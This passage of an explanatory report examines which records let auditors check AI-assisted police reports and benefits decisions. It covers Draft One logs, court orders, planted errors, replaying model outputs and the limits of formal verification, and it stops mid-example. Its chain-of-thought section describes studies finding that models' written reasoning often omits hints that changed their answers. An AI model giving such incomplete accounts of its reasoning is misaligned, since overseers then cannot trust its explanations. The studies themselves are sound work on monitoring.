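A lawyer who has the first draft can compare it with the final report and see what changed. If "made a threatening gesture" appears only in the final report, a person added it. But if it was already in the draft, the lawyer can't be sure the model guessed it, because the officer may have typed it into the box for extra details. Axon tells officers to treat these details as an informal memo that Draft One will "weave" into the narrative. The officer's contribution then becomes part of text that the system labels as AI-generated, and the original words are lost. Keeping the officer's notes would solve this and take up very little storage.

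Deleting drafts can also remove the record of what the AI contributed. Agencies can set Axon's Draft One to delete each draft along with the recordings it came from. A Californian department that chose this setting and kept its reports longer than its recordings would lose drafts it still has to keep. Axon advises agencies in that position to leave the setting off.

The company has also improved the lists. The guide describes a usage report covering every officer in an agency, so a department no longer has to check individual logs to find out who uses the product.

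### Two court orders in Arizona

In November 2026 the Phoenix television station ABC15 reported on two orders by Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court. In each case, he had to decide whether an arrest report established probable cause, the level of evidence needed to hold someone on a charge, without knowing how much of the report came from AI.

ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* describes the first case, in which a state trooper arrested a driver on 29 October. The trooper reported a speed of over 100 miles an hour, a smell of alcohol and open containers in the car. According to a note at the end of the report, a tool called Truleo had helped generate it, and all the facts came from the officer's own account. Fenzel wrote that he could not "meaningfully weigh" whether the officer or the AI had written the allegations, because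 the officer's original account was not included. He found no probable cause "at this time" and released the driver, but prosecutors later filed charges.

In the second case, which involved Draft One, police in Gilbert arrested a woman on 12 November after a domestic disturbance. ABC15 reports that Fenzel found probable cause for two misdemeanours but wrote that "the weight of evidence is limited" because he had little information about how much AI had contributed. He rejected the felony charge of aggravated assault on ordinary grounds, because the narrative lacked facts showing that the alleged victim feared imminent injury.

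The two reports lacked different records. In the Truleo case, Fenzel mentioned the trooper's original account, which was the input to the AI. A law like California's would have required the police to keep the AI's first draft but not that account. In the Gilbert case, the first draft would have helped, because Draft One turned a recording into prose and the officer then edited it.

These are preliminary orders by one commissioner, and Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised the issue. But the county's prosecutors took it seriously enough to send police agencies a sample disclosure two days before the Gilbert arrest. In it, the officer declares that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" and that the officer provided all the facts. This answers the commissioner's question only if it is true, and a judge would have no way to check it.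 It also describes Draft One poorly, since that product generates the first account of events from a recording. A court could learn more from the AI's draft than from a longer disclaimer.

The lawyer for the trooper's department told Pereira and Watts, in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*, that troopers must check each draft against camera footage and that a supervisor must review the report. These rules describe what should happen, as the agent's configuration did in Zhao's email example. The court would have needed a record of the trooper's check to find out what happened with this report.

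### Supervisors could not pick out the AI-assisted reports

Adams and colleagues tested whether experienced readers could recognise machine-written text without a record of its origin. Their participants were 92 police supervisors with an average of 21.8 years' experience of approving reports. The supervisors made 354 assessments of 80 reports from an earlier randomised trial, without knowing which ones involved AI. Officers had written 20 of the 80 with Draft One, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

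The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying AI-assisted reports. Their AUC, a standard measure of discrimination, was 0.50, which means that given one random report of each kind, they would rate the AI-assisted one as more likely to involve AI only half the time.

The supervisors did rate the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer who co-wrote the study, told the ACLU that the difference would move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The evidence for this difference is moderate, because the p-value was 0.038 and accuracy was one of six qualities rated. The AI-assisted reports also tended to score lower on the other five, but a reader who dislikes a report will often mark it down on everything, so the six ratings are not independent evidence. There was no reliable difference in overall quality.

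The supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in each group, even though they found the AI-assisted reports less complete on information that a transcript cannot supply. They would have sent back the rest, so they were not approving reports automatically. A supervisor's signature on the final report is therefore not reliable evidence of who wrote it. Adams and colleagues note that detecting AI is not part of a supervisor's job, and conclude that any rule that relies on supervisors to do it needs a substitute. Keeping the draft is an obvious substitute.

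Officers' own accounts are not a safe substitute either. Adams's team found in the earlier trial that Draft One saved no time. In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an RTI International podcast on police technology, Adams recounts that when the researchers later asked the same officers, about half said it had saved time. If people misjudge how long they spent on a report, they may also misjudge how much of it they wrote.

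### Recording the officer's account first

An officer's memory is the police equivalent of the caseworker's first judgement. The ACLU argues that officers should record what they remember before they see an AI draft, because later information can change a memory. An officer who reads a fluent draft based on the camera's audio may afterwards remember the incident as the draft describes it. Nobody can then separate the officer's own memory from the AI's account, even with a complete history of edits.

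Adams suggests a compromise in which the officer first produces an outline, handwritten notes or a spoken account, the AI turns this into readable prose, and the officer then reviews every sentence. Adams recommends this mainly because he expects people to remember less of a text they reviewed than of one they wrote. He bases that on general research and experience, and Draft One's effect on officers' memories has not yet been measured directly. The method would also leave a better record if the agency kept the notes, because a court could compare what the officer recalled, what the AI made of it and what the officer signed.

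### Review time and the Cigna case

A record of who wrote each sentence doesn't show whether the person who signed had read the parts they didn't write. The simplest evidence is how long they had the document open before signing. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 600-word police narrative takes two and a half minutes to read. If an officer opens it and signs 20 seconds later, they cannot have read it all in that sitting. They might have read it earlier, so the log should record each time they open it.

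If an officer had the report open only briefly, that can be strong evidence against a claim of careful review. A long time is only weak evidence for the claim, because the officer could have left the report open for ten minutes while answering a call.

The best-known dispute over review times concerns the US health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that Cigna's software, PxDx, compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of approved tests and procedures, and passed mismatches to company doctors, who could reject them in batches. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

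Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that did not use AI and sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Patients sued in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed.

Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so that average is strong evidence that the doctors generally didn't read the files, though they may have studied a few of the claims. Whether they did anything wrong depends on what Cigna had promised. If a policy requires only that someone confirm a mismatch between two codes, a doctor may not need the file. If it requires a doctor's judgement about medical need, 300,000 denials at that speed are inconsistent with it.

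A minimum review time would be as easy to get around as a rule requiring caseworkers to open every document, since some would open the file and wait.

### Planted errors and minimum edits

Another way to check whether people read a text is to put mistakes in it. Axon lets agencies insert obvious errors, which some officers call Easter eggs, into each draft, and officers must remove them before submitting the report. One of the company's examples is a spy network that turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels". WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* describes a demonstration in which police in Warren had to remove a suspect's alibi "involving a time loop".

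An officer who removes the absurd sentences about squirrels has at least looked through the text, but may only have skimmed it and could miss plausible errors, which are the ones that matter. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test in Australia in which Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, although she said on the recording that there were no threats. The reviewing officer caught the mistake, but it would have been easy to miss because a threat fits a story about a hidden gun.

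Planting plausible errors would be a better test, and an agency could use the results to estimate how many genuine errors get through. Suppose it plants 20 errors in an officer's drafts over several months, and the officer removes 15, or 75%. If the officer also corrected 30 genuine errors, the drafts probably contained about 40 (30 / 0.75), so around 10 remained. The estimate assumes that genuine errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. The test also requires software that reliably removes any planted error the officer missed, because a false but believable sentence in a real police report could put someone in jail. Running the test on old cases would be safer.

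The results of the planted-error checks also need to be recorded. Every report submitted through Draft One should be free of planted errors, so the report itself doesn't show whether the officer found them at once or only after the software refused it. The audit entries that Axon lists don't include refused attempts, and the saved first draft doesn't help because the software inserts the errors after saving it. EFF also found that Axon had told the Frederick police about a bug that let officers bypass the safeguards on at least three occasions.

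Agencies can require officers to change a minimum share of the words in an AI-generated draft, from 10% to 40%. In Warren the requirement was 10%, and the police commissioner agreed that it was fair to say AI did most of the writing. Deleted and moved words count towards the total, so an officer could meet the 10% requirement for a 400-word draft by moving a 40-word paragraph. A careful officer with a good draft might have to make pointless changes. Because the setting measures only how much of the text changed, it doesn't give an auditor the necessary information about which facts changed.

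### What a logged approval cannot show

The signed statement in Draft One goes further than most approvals. In the default wording, the officer declares that they reviewed the report in detail, that it matches their recollection, and that they are willing to testify to it. The log stores the full wording with the officer's name, but this records only that someone using the officer's account typed the name. An officer can also copy up to half of a draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the software asks for a signature.

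Officers can get into the habit of signing AI-drafted reports without checking them closely. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, warned in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* that an officer may check the first few drafts against every note and recording, then relax after dozens that seem accurate. The log entries for the first and fiftieth reports would look the same. An agency could look for this decline in checking by tracking each officer's review times and edits over several months, though a fall in both might also mean that the drafts had improved.

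Suppose the housing agency had every record listed in the opening table, showing that the caseworker noted a first view, spent 20 minutes on the file, opened the relative's letter, corrected the summary and removed a planted error. The caseworker could still have misread the letter and mistaken a repaid loan for income. Each record is evidence of an action, and a person can perform all of those actions without understanding the case.

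Questioning the person is the closest thing to a test of understanding. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief who also took part in the RTI International podcast, described the worst outcome as an officer saying under cross-examination, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it." The agency could find such cases earlier by picking a few recent refusals at random and asking the caseworker, without the file, what the claimant's evidence was. A caseworker who can't answer may have forgotten, so the questions should come within a day or two of the refusal. Good answers would show that the caseworker knew the case, but not whether the reasons they gave decided it.

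## Recorded reasons and re-running a decision

Rule R-1 requires the housing agency's caseworkers to enter a reason for every refusal. Suppose that the reason for the 10:16 refusal is "undeclared income of £2,400", and that the language model also produced a page of reasoning before it wrote its summary. A reviewer might want three things from these records:

- to know what happened: the model scored the claim at 0.81 and the caseworker refused it
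- to reproduce it: the same model, given the same file, scores the claim at 0.81 again
- to explain it: the £2,400 payment raised the score, and the caseworker refused because of that payment

An audit record may allow an agency to confirm, reproduce or explain a score without allowing all three. The agency could have an accurate log of the score but be unable to produce it again because the vendor has replaced the model. It could also reproduce the score without learning which facts in the file raised it. Written reasons may not provide that explanation, because even a fluent and sincere reason may not be what decided the case.

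### How researchers test a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that checking this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only a model's actions and outputs. The text also helps the model reach its answer, because each new word depends on the words before it. For example, a model that has written down a subtotal can use it in the next step.

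Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). Nobody can easily read that process from the model's internal arithmetic, so researchers usually change something in the question and see what happens. Chua and Evans (2025) describe a common version of the test in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*:

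1. Ask a multiple-choice question. In their example, the question is which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly answers "Mississippian".
2. Ask again, but add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges that the hint changed the answer.

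One reply in the example includes the thought "I should respect the professor's choice". Another states that the Hohokam built the mounds but does not mention the professor. A reader who saw only the second reply would think it was an ordinary mistake about archaeology.

DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to solve problems by reasoning in writing, acknowledged the professor in 59% of the answers that switched, compared with 7% for a related model without that training. Results also depended heavily on the hint. When the user objected and asked "Are you sure?", hardly any model gave the objection as its reason for switching.

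In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used six types of hint to test whether models' written reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a long explanation isn't evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the same six types of hint on twelve models whose weights anyone can download.

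| Test | Model | Hint | Switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | Professor's opinion | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | Black square beside an option | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Six types | 39% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Six types | 25% |
| Young | Twelve downloadable models | Six types | 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model |

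These figures describe models from 2025 and early 2026 and are not very precise even for those. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 answers produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The methods use different criteria for what counts as an acknowledgement. Chua and Evans, for example, required the reasoning to describe the hint's effect and did not count just mentioning the professor.

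Chua and Evans also looked for a reason why models leave hints out by asking another model, GPT-4o, to grade replies as a training system might. It gave higher marks to replies that omitted the hint. A model trained on such grades may learn to write tidy arguments instead of accurate ones. This evidence is indirect because Chua and Evans did not have the grading models that developers used.

### Which text the operator can save

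In a keyword search of Young's results, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but about 28.6% of the final answers did. An agency that saved only the answers would therefore lose most of the acknowledgements.

The agency may be unable to record the full reasoning, because some vendors do not provide it. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what vendors' documentation offered in May 2026. OpenAI's reasoning models returned summaries of their reasoning and a count of its length. Some of Anthropic's models left the reasoning out by default, and one display option was a summary written by a model. A summary can leave out a hint that the model acknowledged in its full reasoning, and the agency could not check for such omissions.

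### Whether leaving out a hint makes the reasoning false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model produces its answer through a vast number of small calculations, so any readable account must omit most of them. A text that doesn't mention the professor may still describe other steps that mattered.

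They tested this by replacing the reasoning with three dots and asking for the answer again. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. In many of their settings, more than 20% of the texts that had failed the hint test passed this one, and in one setting 60% did.

They also had each model answer the same question 128 times. Let n be the number of answers that switched to the hint, and c the number of those whose reasoning acknowledged it. The chance that at least one of k randomly chosen texts acknowledges the hint is:

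1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. With the professor hint, this chance came close to 90% for one small model at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since the model often acknowledges the hint when given more attempts. Extra attempts made little difference when the hints were black squares or hidden labels.

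This defence of the models is fair, but it does not help the housing agency much. Suppose that all 128 answers switched and 16 of the texts acknowledged the hint. The formula then gives about a 90% chance that at least one of sixteen texts acknowledges the hint, but only 12.5% for a single text, and the agency's file holds one. Incomplete reasons can also do as much harm as false ones. If a refusal letter gives three true reasons but omits the one that decided the case, the claimant will prepare an appeal that does not address it.

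*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without planted hints. The problem is therefore not limited to hint tests, which can be criticised as artificial because a real benefits file wouldn't contain a hint such as a professor's opinion. One sign of unfaithful reasoning was that a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. The agency could run a similar check by asking its model whether the £2,400 is income and, separately, whether it is a repaid loan. If the model answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, neither argument is a reliable guide to how it treats such payments.

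### The position in late 2026

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend against treating written reasoning as a sufficient explanation without further checks, though they would keep using it for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava are more optimistic but also want tests of what causes an answer. The two groups disagree mainly on how bad the existing evidence is.

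Newer models may make the problem worse. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI studied how training affects written reasoning. As models get better at predicting text, they also get better at solving problems without writing any reasoning, so they have less need to write down the step that mattered. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains, which makes it better able to leave that step out. Wang and colleagues call their measures of these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for how well a monitor can follow a model, but they expect the reasoning of more capable models to be harder to monitor. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, likewise reports that frontier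 models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

The agency should still save whatever reasoning it can get. If the text for one claim cites the claimant's nationality as grounds for suspicion, the agency has found a serious problem. But it can't conclude that nationality had no effect just because thousands of texts never mention it.

### When people explain choices they did not make

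People's accounts of their own decisions have a similar weakness. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) demonstrated it in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They asked 120 people to choose the more attractive face in each of fifteen pairs of photographs of women. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on three of these trials used a card trick to substitute the photograph the participant had just rejected.

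Participants noticed the swap at once in 13% of the 354 analysed trials. Including everyone who later said that something had seemed wrong raised the figure to at most 26%. In the other trials, people explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers found no differences in emotion, specificity or certainty between these explanations and those for genuine choices. They named the effect choice blindness.

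The experiment shows that a detailed, confident and sincere reason can be made up. It does not show how often this happens outside the laboratory. The participants made quick judgements of taste with nothing at stake, and the experimenters deliberately deceived them, whereas a caseworker applies rules to a file and can reread the documents. The experiment also does not show that participants made up their reasons in the trials without a swap.

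One lesson for the agency is that it matters when a reason is recorded. A caseworker who has to justify a refusal six weeks later, after an appeal, is in a position rather like the participants', because both are asked to explain an outcome already in front of them. A reason entered before the letter goes out at least can't have been written to answer the appeal.

A written reason is also useful even if it played no part in the decision, because the reviewer can check it against the facts of the claim. For example, the reviewer can check "undeclared income of £2,400" against the relative's letter. If the payment was a repaid loan, the stated ground for the refusal is wrong.

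### A form that asks for reasons in one direction

The design of a form can determine which decisions have recorded reasons. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends cases and actions to immigration officials. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained the tool's training materials, says IPIC makes recommendations on deportations and immigration bail conditions.

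Asian Lite (2024) reports that, under the manuals, an official who rejects the tool's recommendation to send someone back to their home country must write an explanation and tick boxes giving the reasons. An official who agrees clicks a button marked "accept" and confirms that other Home Office systems are up to date, but gives no explanation. Privacy International fears that this encourages officials to approve recommendations without examining them.

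The Home Office declined to comment when asked whether the design favours acceptance. Officials describe IPIC as a rules-based workflow tool that suggests which case or action to look at next. In a statement quoted by the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, the Home Office says a staff member considers every recommendation and there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It also says IPIC does not make automated decisions. Privacy International took its objections to the ICO in August 2025, in *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*.

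The absence of targets addresses pressure from managers, but not the extra work of rejecting a recommendation. If a rejection took three minutes longer than an acceptance, an official who rejected ten of the day's 40 recommendations would spend an extra half hour on them. The manuals show that the form makes rejection more work, but they can't show whether officials accept more recommendations as a result. The Home Office could find out by requiring a random half of its officials to give a reason for both choices and comparing their acceptance rates with those of the other half.

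The effect on the record doesn't depend on how officials behave. If they accept 900 of 1,000 recommendations, the file contains 100 explanations, all for rejections. An auditor can examine why officials disagreed with the tool, which helps in correcting the tool's rules. For the 900 accepted recommendations, the form records only a click.

Rule R-1 is also lopsided, because it requires a reason only for refusals. A caseworker in a hurry can save time by approving a claim. The agency may prefer this, because a wrongful refusal can leave someone without a home, but it will have little evidence about claims that caseworkers wrongly approved. Requiring a reason for every decision would put a reason in every record, though some caseworkers would probably paste in the same sentence each time. Asking for reasons on a random sample of approvals would take less work and might produce more careful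 answers.

### What to save for a replay

A replay runs a recorded decision again from its saved inputs and settings. It can test only the machine's part of the decision. For the housing claim, the agency would need to have saved the following:

| Item | Housing example | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The file as it stood at 10:14, and the instructions to the language model | The replay includes documents that arrived later |
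| Model version | The exact versions of the scoring model and the language model | An update changes the score or the summary |
| Settings | The limit on the summary's length, and how varied its wording may be | The new summary is longer or differently worded |
| Retrieved documents | The passages that the software selected from the file for the summary | The software selects other passages, perhaps including the relative's letter |
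| Tool results | The bank balance that a lookup returned that morning | The replay uses today's balance |
| Random seed | The number that starts the software's sequence of random choices | The software makes different random choices |

The agency also needs the original score and summary, or it will have nothing to compare the replay with.

A replay should use the saved tool results instead of calling the tools again. If an AI agent handled a claim and the agency reran the agent with its tools on, it might send the claimant a second refusal letter.

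The model version is often the hardest item to preserve, since a vendor may update or withdraw it. Young retested DeepSeek-R1 through a hosted service and noted that the model might have changed since the earlier test. An agency can keep the old version for as long as appeals are possible if it runs its own copy of the model. If it relies on a vendor's hosted model, it should ask the vendor how long each version will stay available.

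### Why the same input can give different outputs

Even with every item in the table, a language model may not produce the same text twice. Engineers can set its "temperature" to zero so it always picks the word with the highest score. This leaves no random choices for a seed to control, so the output should be the same every time. Chua and Evans used this setting, but their models still changed 1% to 5% of their answers without any hint, because of either this instability or small differences in the prompt.

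The AI company Thinking Machines traced much of the problem to the way servers handle many users at once, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). It happens in four steps:

1. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. The software may add up the same numbers in a different order for a large batch than for a small one.
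3. Computers round numbers as they go, so a different order can change the last digits of the result.
4. If two candidate words have almost equal scores, that tiny change can reverse their order. The model then writes a different word, and everything after it may differ too.

The agency's request doesn't mix with the text of other users' requests. But the load on the server varies unpredictably, and the batch size varies with it, according to the company's post, quoted by software developer Willison (2025). The agency can't record the load or batch size in its own log, because it doesn't know who else was using the server at 10:14.

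Thinking Machines measured the effect by giving a large Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. *The Unseen Variable* reports that the ordinary software produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words). They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In a summary of a benefits file, a similar difference could affect whether the next sentence mentions a letter.

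The company then changed the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were now identical, but the change slowed the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26 with the ordinary software. Exact replay of a language model is therefore possible if whoever runs the server accepts slower replies, but an agency that rents a model can only ask the vendor to provide it.

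### Replaying the score of 0.81

The agency's risk score may come from a simple statistical model that multiplies each fact about the claim by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Such a model should return the same score to two decimal places every time, so one replay is enough. If the score comes from a language model on a shared server, the reviewer should run the replay many times. A hundred runs might give one of these results:

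- All of them return 0.81. The saved score fits the saved file and model version.
- They range from 0.79 to 0.82, and 60 are above the 0.80 threshold. Whether a caseworker ever saw this claim depended partly on how busy the server was.
- All of them return 0.74. Chance variation is an unlikely explanation, so the reviewer should look for a wrong model version, a missing input or an altered record.

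A match on a two-digit score is weak evidence that the agency used the right model, since another version could easily also return 0.81. If the agency had saved the score as 0.813492, a coincidence would be much less likely. An exact match on a 200-word summary would be even stronger evidence.

A successful replay proves that the saved inputs, model version and settings can produce the saved output, but not that they produced it when the decision was made. After an appeal, an agency could alter the inputs, run the model on them again and save the new output, and the false record would replay perfectly. An outside timestamp from the day of the decision, covering the inputs, model version and output, would rule this out. Cryptographic proofs of computation can also tie an output to a particular model.

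Re-running a decision reproduces errors as well as correct results. If the software never passed the relative's letter to the language model, every re-run will produce a summary without it. The matching summaries would confirm that the agency's system worked as it usually does, but not that it handled the claim correctly.

Replay explains a score better when the reviewer changes one input at a time. Suppose the score falls from 0.81 to 0.55 when the reviewer removes the £2,400 payment, but stays at 0.81 when the reviewer adds a field marking the payment as a repaid loan. The payment raised the score, and the explanation for it had no effect. This is better evidence than any reasoning the model might write about itself, because it comes from the model's behaviour on this claim. It can still mislead. If the file had contained two suspicious payments and either was enough to produce a high score,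 removing them one at a time would suggest that neither mattered.

The caseworker can't repeat the decision under the original conditions, because they now remember the claim and know about the appeal. The nearest substitute is to give the original file to ten other caseworkers who know nothing about the case. The agency can't learn from their decisions why the first caseworker refused the claim, but if eight of the ten would approve it, the agency has good grounds to review the refusal.

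## What a formal proof shows about a system in use

Re-running a decision tests the software on a single case. The housing agency may want a guarantee about every case, for example that its software never sends a refusal letter unless a signed-in caseworker has entered a decision and a reason. No set of tests can cover every possible sequence of clicks, crashes and updates. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a model of the software meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the software must do.

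Suppose that a contractor gives the agency such a proof. The agency can conclude that its refusals are safe from this fault only if five things are true:

1. The model of the software satisfies the specification.
2. The specification captures what matters. (This one would accept a full stop as a reason.)
3. The software that the agency runs matches the model.
4. The environment meets the proof's assumptions, such as a database that never loses an entry.
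5. People use the system as the proof assumes, for instance without sharing passwords.

The proof establishes only the first premise. The agency needs tests, inspections and records to support the other four.

### The argument over program verification

Alan Turing proved a small program correct in 1948, according to McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*. By the 1980s the US Defense Department was spending millions of dollars on such proofs, but Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argued that they could not make computer-controlled missile launches safe. Designers form a simplified picture of the problem, then write both the specification and the program in terms of that picture. A proof shows that the program is consistent with the specification, but not that the picture fits the world. Smith wanted computer scientists to call what a proof shows "relative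 consistency" instead of "correctness".

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, argued that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". He reasoned that mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a machine is a physical cause, and people can learn how physical things behave only from experience.

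Ten computer scientists answered in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and argued that he had attacked a goal that researchers in the field did not hold. Fetzer replied that two of the field's founders, C. A. R. Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, had held it. People quoted Hoare as writing that anyone could in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text alone. A mathematician, Richard Dudley, later pointed out that the quotation left out four of Hoare's words, "in any given environment", which make the claim depend on the environment.

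Dudley was correcting Barwise (1989), whose *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* is the most useful guide to the dispute. Barwise treats program verification as applied mathematics. Engineers can learn about a machine from a theorem about a model to the extent that the model fits the machine, just as surveyors can use a theorem of geometry. Barwise calls forgetting the difference between the model and the machine the "Fallacy of Identification". Some of Fetzer's critics argued that the gap between an electronic circuit and its mathematical description is too small to matter. Barwise largely agreed about circuits, but thought that models of a computer's surroundings and users were far less reliable.

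Fetzer and his critics disagreed less than the tone of their letters suggests. He was right that a proof cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do, but it can still be good evidence, as they argued.

### Programs that meet the wrong specification

Smith gives an example of an incomplete specification. A programmer who wants to split a number into factors specifies that, given C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, then enters 14 and expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14. If the programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, the program can still meet the specification by returning −1 and −14.

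Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, a research system that keeps several servers in agreement and has a machine-checked proof. Networks sometimes deliver one request twice, and a server that acts on both copies might make the same payment twice. IronFleet's code discarded duplicates, but its specification did not require this. The researchers disabled this safeguard by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers already knew of the omission and did not consider it a bug, because an application built on IronFleet could discard duplicates itself. But anyone who assumed that "verified" covered duplicates would have been wrong.

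Fonseca and colleagues recommend deliberately breaking a program to see whether the proof fails. The agency could ask its contractor to delete the line of code that requires a reason. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not cover reasons, and agency staff can understand that result without any mathematics. The method finds only omissions that somebody thinks to test for, or that a tool happens to expose by making random changes.

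Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, was one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer. In a later column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements" and that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent. Her position is very close to Smith's.

### Where the bugs were in three verified systems

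Fonseca and colleagues studied IronFleet and two other research systems, Verdi and Chapar. All three are distributed systems, in which several computers hold copies of the same data so that one can fail without stopping the service. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code, duplicating and reordering messages, and simulating faults, and found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
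|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the proved part to the network, disk and users | 11 | A user could hide extra commands inside one request |
| Specification | 2 | No requirement to discard duplicate requests |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported a false program as verified |
| The proved protocols | 0 | None found |

Finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems is impressive, because protocols for getting computers to agree on shared data are notoriously hard to implement. The researchers also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. A proved component can break its specification only if the programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification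 or the tools, happens to hide it.

Two of the bugs in Verdi's unverified code could lose records. Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data and then cleared its log. It erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Also, when a server restarted and could not open its snapshot file, perhaps because too many files were open, it treated the snapshot as missing and answered requests as though the earlier operations had never happened. If the housing agency had stored its decisions in this system, refusals could have disappeared from the log despite a valid proof of the protocol.

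Chapar failed because its algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. One lost message could stop another server's users from ever seeing an update. The developers answered that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes, which is true but does not help a user whose network behaves differently.

IronFleet's tools could report successful verification to a developer when no proof existed. If the program that searches for proofs crashed, another tool misread the output and reported success, whatever program it was checking. The released copy did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries.

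These three systems are research prototypes, so the pattern may not hold everywhere, but commercial experience is similar. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, a 2026 post by Antithesis, which sells software testing, describes faults in production versions of Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Antithesis believes that Raft implementations would have vastly more bugs if the protocol had no formal specification. But programmers still have to turn the specification into code, and the code depends on assumptions that the specification does not cover.

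### Neural networks and the order of addition

For neural networks, the match between model and machine can fail because of ordinary arithmetic. A network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results and repeats this many times. Verification tools usually reason about exact arithmetic, but computers round. In double precision, the common 64-bit format:

- (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0
- (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

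In exact arithmetic both answers are 1. The format can store only every second whole number around 10^16, so the computer rounds 10^16 + 1 to 10^16.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if every property it reports as proved is true of the network computed with exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if every such property is true of the network as deployed, regardless of the order in which the machine performs additions. They prove that the methods current verifiers use to achieve theoretical soundness do not ensure practical soundness.

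The proof needs nothing more complicated than a sum. Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper bound. The software rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the exact answer always stays between them. Take the sum 1 + 1 + 10^16 − 10^16:

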